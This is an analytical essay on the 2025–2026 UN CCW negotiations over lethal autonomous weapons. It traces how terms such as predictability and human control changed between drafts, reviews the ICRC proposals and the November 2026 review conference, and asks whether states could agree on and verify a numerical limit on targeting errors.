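In 2019, the experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, which SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, included in its 2020 yearbook. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment. The terms "reliability", "predictability" and "human judgment" don't appear. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms, and to a responsible chain of human command and control.

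Later drafts included reliability and predictability, but the rolling text of 18 December 2025 left them out. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers at a January consultation wanted the language back. The chair restored it in the version of 5 June 2026, which became part of the July draft of the group's final report.

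The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization with a formal role in upholding the law of war, wanted states to keep that draft as a minimum. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft also required traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a system did, and explainability, which lets people understand why.

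Pakistan made the most careful argument for all four terms at the session on 2 September, recorded in another United Nations transcript. Under the draft, people would rely on a weapon's anticipated effects to judge whether using it was lawful. Pakistan argued that they could do so only if they could foresee the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that their forecast would be useful only if the weapon then behaved consistently (reliability). Without traceability and explainability, it argued, nobody could properly investigate an attack or hold anyone accountable.

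This is persuasive, but none of the four terms limits the number of wrong strikes. A weapon that attacks every vehicle heavier than three tonnes is highly predictable and reliable, but it will also hit buses. Predictability helps because a commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from roads that buses use.

Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning and that it didn't understand how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define them but called a text that only mentioned them problematic. According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, Australia recognized that some states needed the terms but said their separate technical meanings had been a challenge. The two states had a point, because a lawyer could call a weapon with a steady error rate either predictable or unpredictable. Still, the group had 30 days of formal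 meetings over three years to write a definition.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September still contained some of this wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru that afternoon welcomed the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had equal standing. Delegations adopted the report the next night. Human Rights Watch reported that it no longer mentioned predictability or reliability.

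Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but didn't name the delegations. Much of the final bargaining took place in informal sessions, so the public record doesn't reliably show who insisted on the last deletions. Russia had stated its objection openly, but that doesn't prove it acted alone.

### What changed between December and September

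The table compares the three versions. The June column is based on the ICRC's description of the July draft, and the last column is based on what the chair and delegations said about the report as they negotiated and adopted it.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must know | The weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | The same, with predictable and reliable targeting functions | Its use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
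| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | Testing that includes realistic and variable environments | Technical details left for later |
| Weapons ruled out | Inherently indiscriminate ones, and ones whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Much the same | Bans on use remain, but not the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four detailed measures | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |

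The December text from the GGE on LAWS said that states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, through testing and training for commanders and operators. In September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording required only that people be able to understand. An army could meet this weaker requirement by providing an excellent manual, even if nobody read it. It could therefore comply even if a commander avoided learning about a defect, as Kwik's hypothetical commander does.

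The chair said the group had adjusted the wording on testing over time so that states would test in simulations and not turn a battlefield into a testing ground, as Russia appears to have done in Zaporizhzhia. That was a good reason, but his August suggestions also removed the word "realistic" because delegations couldn't agree on what made a simulation realistic. Australia wanted the word back, and the overconfidence of the Air Force targeting program supports its position.

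All these measures were recommendations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argued in *Box IV* (2026) that the requirements on testing and legal review should become treaty obligations.

The bans on use mostly restate existing law. The clause on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit comes closest to a rule against unpredictable weapons. The United States said it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but wouldn't support a new prohibition, because existing ones already covered this.

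The description of an autonomous weapon also affects how much the report covers. The chair explained, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, that a weapon may fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The description does cover a weapon that can choose among all objects of a certain class. It excludes software that only proposes targets to a person, so the report would have changed little about how officers used Lavender or Maven.

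### Human judgment and control

In December, the text said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to make the use and effects of a weapon lawful. It listed ways to provide this: commanders could limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon shouldn't be able to significantly change its mission by itself, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to destroy or deactivate itself.

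Varella reports that American delegates wouldn't accept "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought this too weak. Good faith is a low standard for avoiding mistakes, because an officer who approves an inaccurate target list after 20 seconds may sincerely believe it is correct.

By September, the chair had reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Israel welcomed the change because the old order might suggest that a person had to keep controlling the weapon throughout an attack. Britain argued that human control was only one part of a broader set of controls. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" before both nouns.

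An officer might set a weapon to attack fast boats approaching a naval base for the next hour, after limiting the area and checking that no fishing boats are nearby. Those precautions may be enough if control means limiting the weapon's effects. But if control means being able to act on one's judgment until the attack ends, the officer also needs a working radio link in case a ferry appears. Singapore objected to a proposal along the lines of the second definition, saying that air defence threats may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

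The ICRC doesn't demand a live link either. It told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon, but that people must control its effects in each attack. It treated the listed measures as a minimum and wanted the limit on the number of attacks restored. As with cluster munitions, inspectors could check such a limit by counting warheads.

The United States called the report's paragraphs on control and judgment a critical advance. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying them. Both can be right, since the group agreed on a concept that several states still read differently. Türkiye put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

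None of these formulas sets how many errors a military may accept. A well-informed commander could exercise human judgment at every stage and still choose the strike threshold of 0.18 calculated earlier.

### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC asked for two additions that would restrict what autonomous weapons may attack. It proposed banning any that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The Mine Ban Treaty uses the same words to define an antipersonnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

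The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one after they get off. A camera that recognizes the bus perfectly may not detect that change. Recognizing a tank comes much closer to establishing that it is a lawful target. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a restriction, but the July draft didn't.

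These proposals would reduce errors without setting a maximum error rate. A drone restricted to tanks could still mistake a farm vehicle for one. The proposals would also rule out some lawful attacks, such as one on a bus full of soldiers or on infantry crossing an empty field. A navy could accept the limits fairly easily, but an army that wants drones to find enemy soldiers behind a front where signals are jammed would lose that capability.

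### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report recommended that the review conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. States disagreed about the next step at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and said that more deliberation wouldn't settle anything. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States wanted the talks to continue for several years, with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Panama doubted the value of another expert group without a negotiating mandate and suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol.

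In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were among the CCW's 128 parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organizations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol and accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

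The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by majority vote. In October 2026, it approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states supported the previous year's resolution, which used softer language, asking the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". At least 35 of the 163 states can't be CCW parties, because the convention has only 128. The vote shows broad support, but it doesn't bind any state and can't override an objection in Geneva.

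The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority favoured binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

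Anews reports that the new mandate gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. It could become a binding protocol or a political declaration. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, although the Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states apply the existing convention. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

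The result goes further than that of the 2021 review conference, because this time the experts at least have an instrument to write. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how the 2021 conference, facing resistance from Russia, the United States and others, only sent the subject back to the experts.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States are among the states that say existing law suffices, Reuters (2026) reported in March. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern attacks with any weapon. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. If Russia is right, a badly written ban could lead armies to use artillery instead of an accurate autonomous weapon.

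American lawyers also worry about accidentally changing the law by restating it. They objected to a sentence saying that humanitarian law applies regardless of technology, because some of its rules apply only to particular weapons, such as mines. The chair accepted the objection and removed the reference. A state could also reasonably fear that a court would read new words such as "predictable" as adding a duty the state had never agreed to.

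Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they think it gives too little guidance. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when or where. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would develop its own approach and interpretation. The legal test of what a reasonable attacker would have believed is hard to apply when an engineer set the strike threshold months before the attack and the commander never saw it.

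The case for new rules on tolerance for errors seems stronger the more specific the rules are. Two careful lawyers could apply existing law to a weapon that mistakes one bus in 500 for an armoured vehicle and disagree about whether an army may use it near a road. The elements that states adopted in September probably wouldn't settle their disagreement. A binding treaty that only repeated those elements might improve accountability without making any weapon more accurate.

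### Could states agree on a number?

The ICRC pointed out to the experts that their measures on human control set no specific thresholds, not even a maximum area or duration. An accuracy standard would be harder to write than the CCW's time limits for mines.

Because the share of correct identifications depends on how common real targets are, a treaty would do better to limit the rate at which a weapon flags things that aren't targets. States could then limit the expected number of wrong attacks per mission to, say, 0.05, or one wrong attack in 20 missions. The figures below are invented and assume that the weapon attacks every vehicle it flags.

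| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Most civilian vehicles allowed in the search area | Vehicles needed for a test with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | About 300,000 |

Under the middle column, a weapon's accuracy limits where a commander may use it. An army could still use a mediocre detector in an empty desert but not on a motorway. The commander would need a decent estimate of the traffic, which may be hard to get behind enemy lines.

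The last column shows how many civilian vehicles the software would have to examine without a mistake to establish the claimed rate with 95 per cent confidence. The vehicles and scenes would have to vary enough, since 30,000 frames of the same 50 lorries would be weak evidence. Snow, smoke and camouflage would each need separate tests. Simulation would make such large tests practical, but their value would depend on whether the simulated lorries resembled real ones, and delegations couldn't agree on the word "realistic".

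Most governments would want to do the testing themselves. The December text encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

An outside laboratory wouldn't necessarily need either, because it could show the software a secret set of images and count the mistakes. But the results would also reveal which disguises fool the weapon, and that information would be valuable to an enemy. As a compromise, a state might run sealed tests at its own base, with foreign observers present, and publish only whether the weapon passed. The observers would still need a way to confirm that the weapon uses the same software that was tested.

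Even then, a military could cheat simply by passing the test at a strict setting and changing one number afterward. Inspectors couldn't check the settings of 10,000 drones at the front, and the CCW has no inspectors.

Battlefield evidence, such as the code that investigators read in Zaporizhzhia, could help a little. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, software trained to find people would be good evidence of a violation. A threshold recovered from a captured drone would be much weaker evidence until somebody tested what error rate it produced. Armies could also encrypt the data.

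A numerical standard therefore looks workable for a military's own weapons, or for weapons that allies buy together. Enemies who agreed to one would find it very hard to verify each other's compliance. Limits on the number of warheads or the kinds of target are cruder, but a rival is more likely to notice violations.

### What the positions say about military interests

Several states clearly want to use autonomous weapons without a person staying in contact with them throughout the attack. Singapore gave a practical reason for this, and the jamming in Ukraine is another. Governments also want to protect their software and decide for themselves how to investigate mistakes. Russia asked the group to delete a paragraph on effective internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents, which it called an attempt to interfere in domestic affairs. Pakistan replied that the wording left the choice of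 mechanism to each state, and the chair then shortened the paragraph.

All of this would suit a military with excellent weapons as well as one that tolerated many wrong strikes. A state might oppose a test because its drones often attack buses and would fail, or because its drones are very accurate and the test would teach enemies how to fool them. In either case, it might tell the meeting that the terms were unclear.

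The United States resists binding rules, perhaps because it wants to be able to waive or rewrite its testing standard later, worries about foreign courts, or doubts that Russia and China would comply. A simple dislike of testing can't explain its resistance, since the Pentagon already requires realistic testing of its own weapons under Directive 3000.09.

Support for strict rules doesn't prove good practice either. A state with no autonomous weapons gives up little by banning them, and one with a stronger neighbour may hope a ban will slow that neighbour down. Pakistan borders a richer rival, though its argument about predictability is sound whatever its motives.

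Russia said that it would accept work on defining predictability and the other disputed terms, and the new mandate gives the experts two years for that. How Russia responds may offer some evidence of why it objected. Its objection was probably about the wording if it proposes definitions that a tester could use, but the wording was probably not its main concern if it rejects every definition that others suggest.
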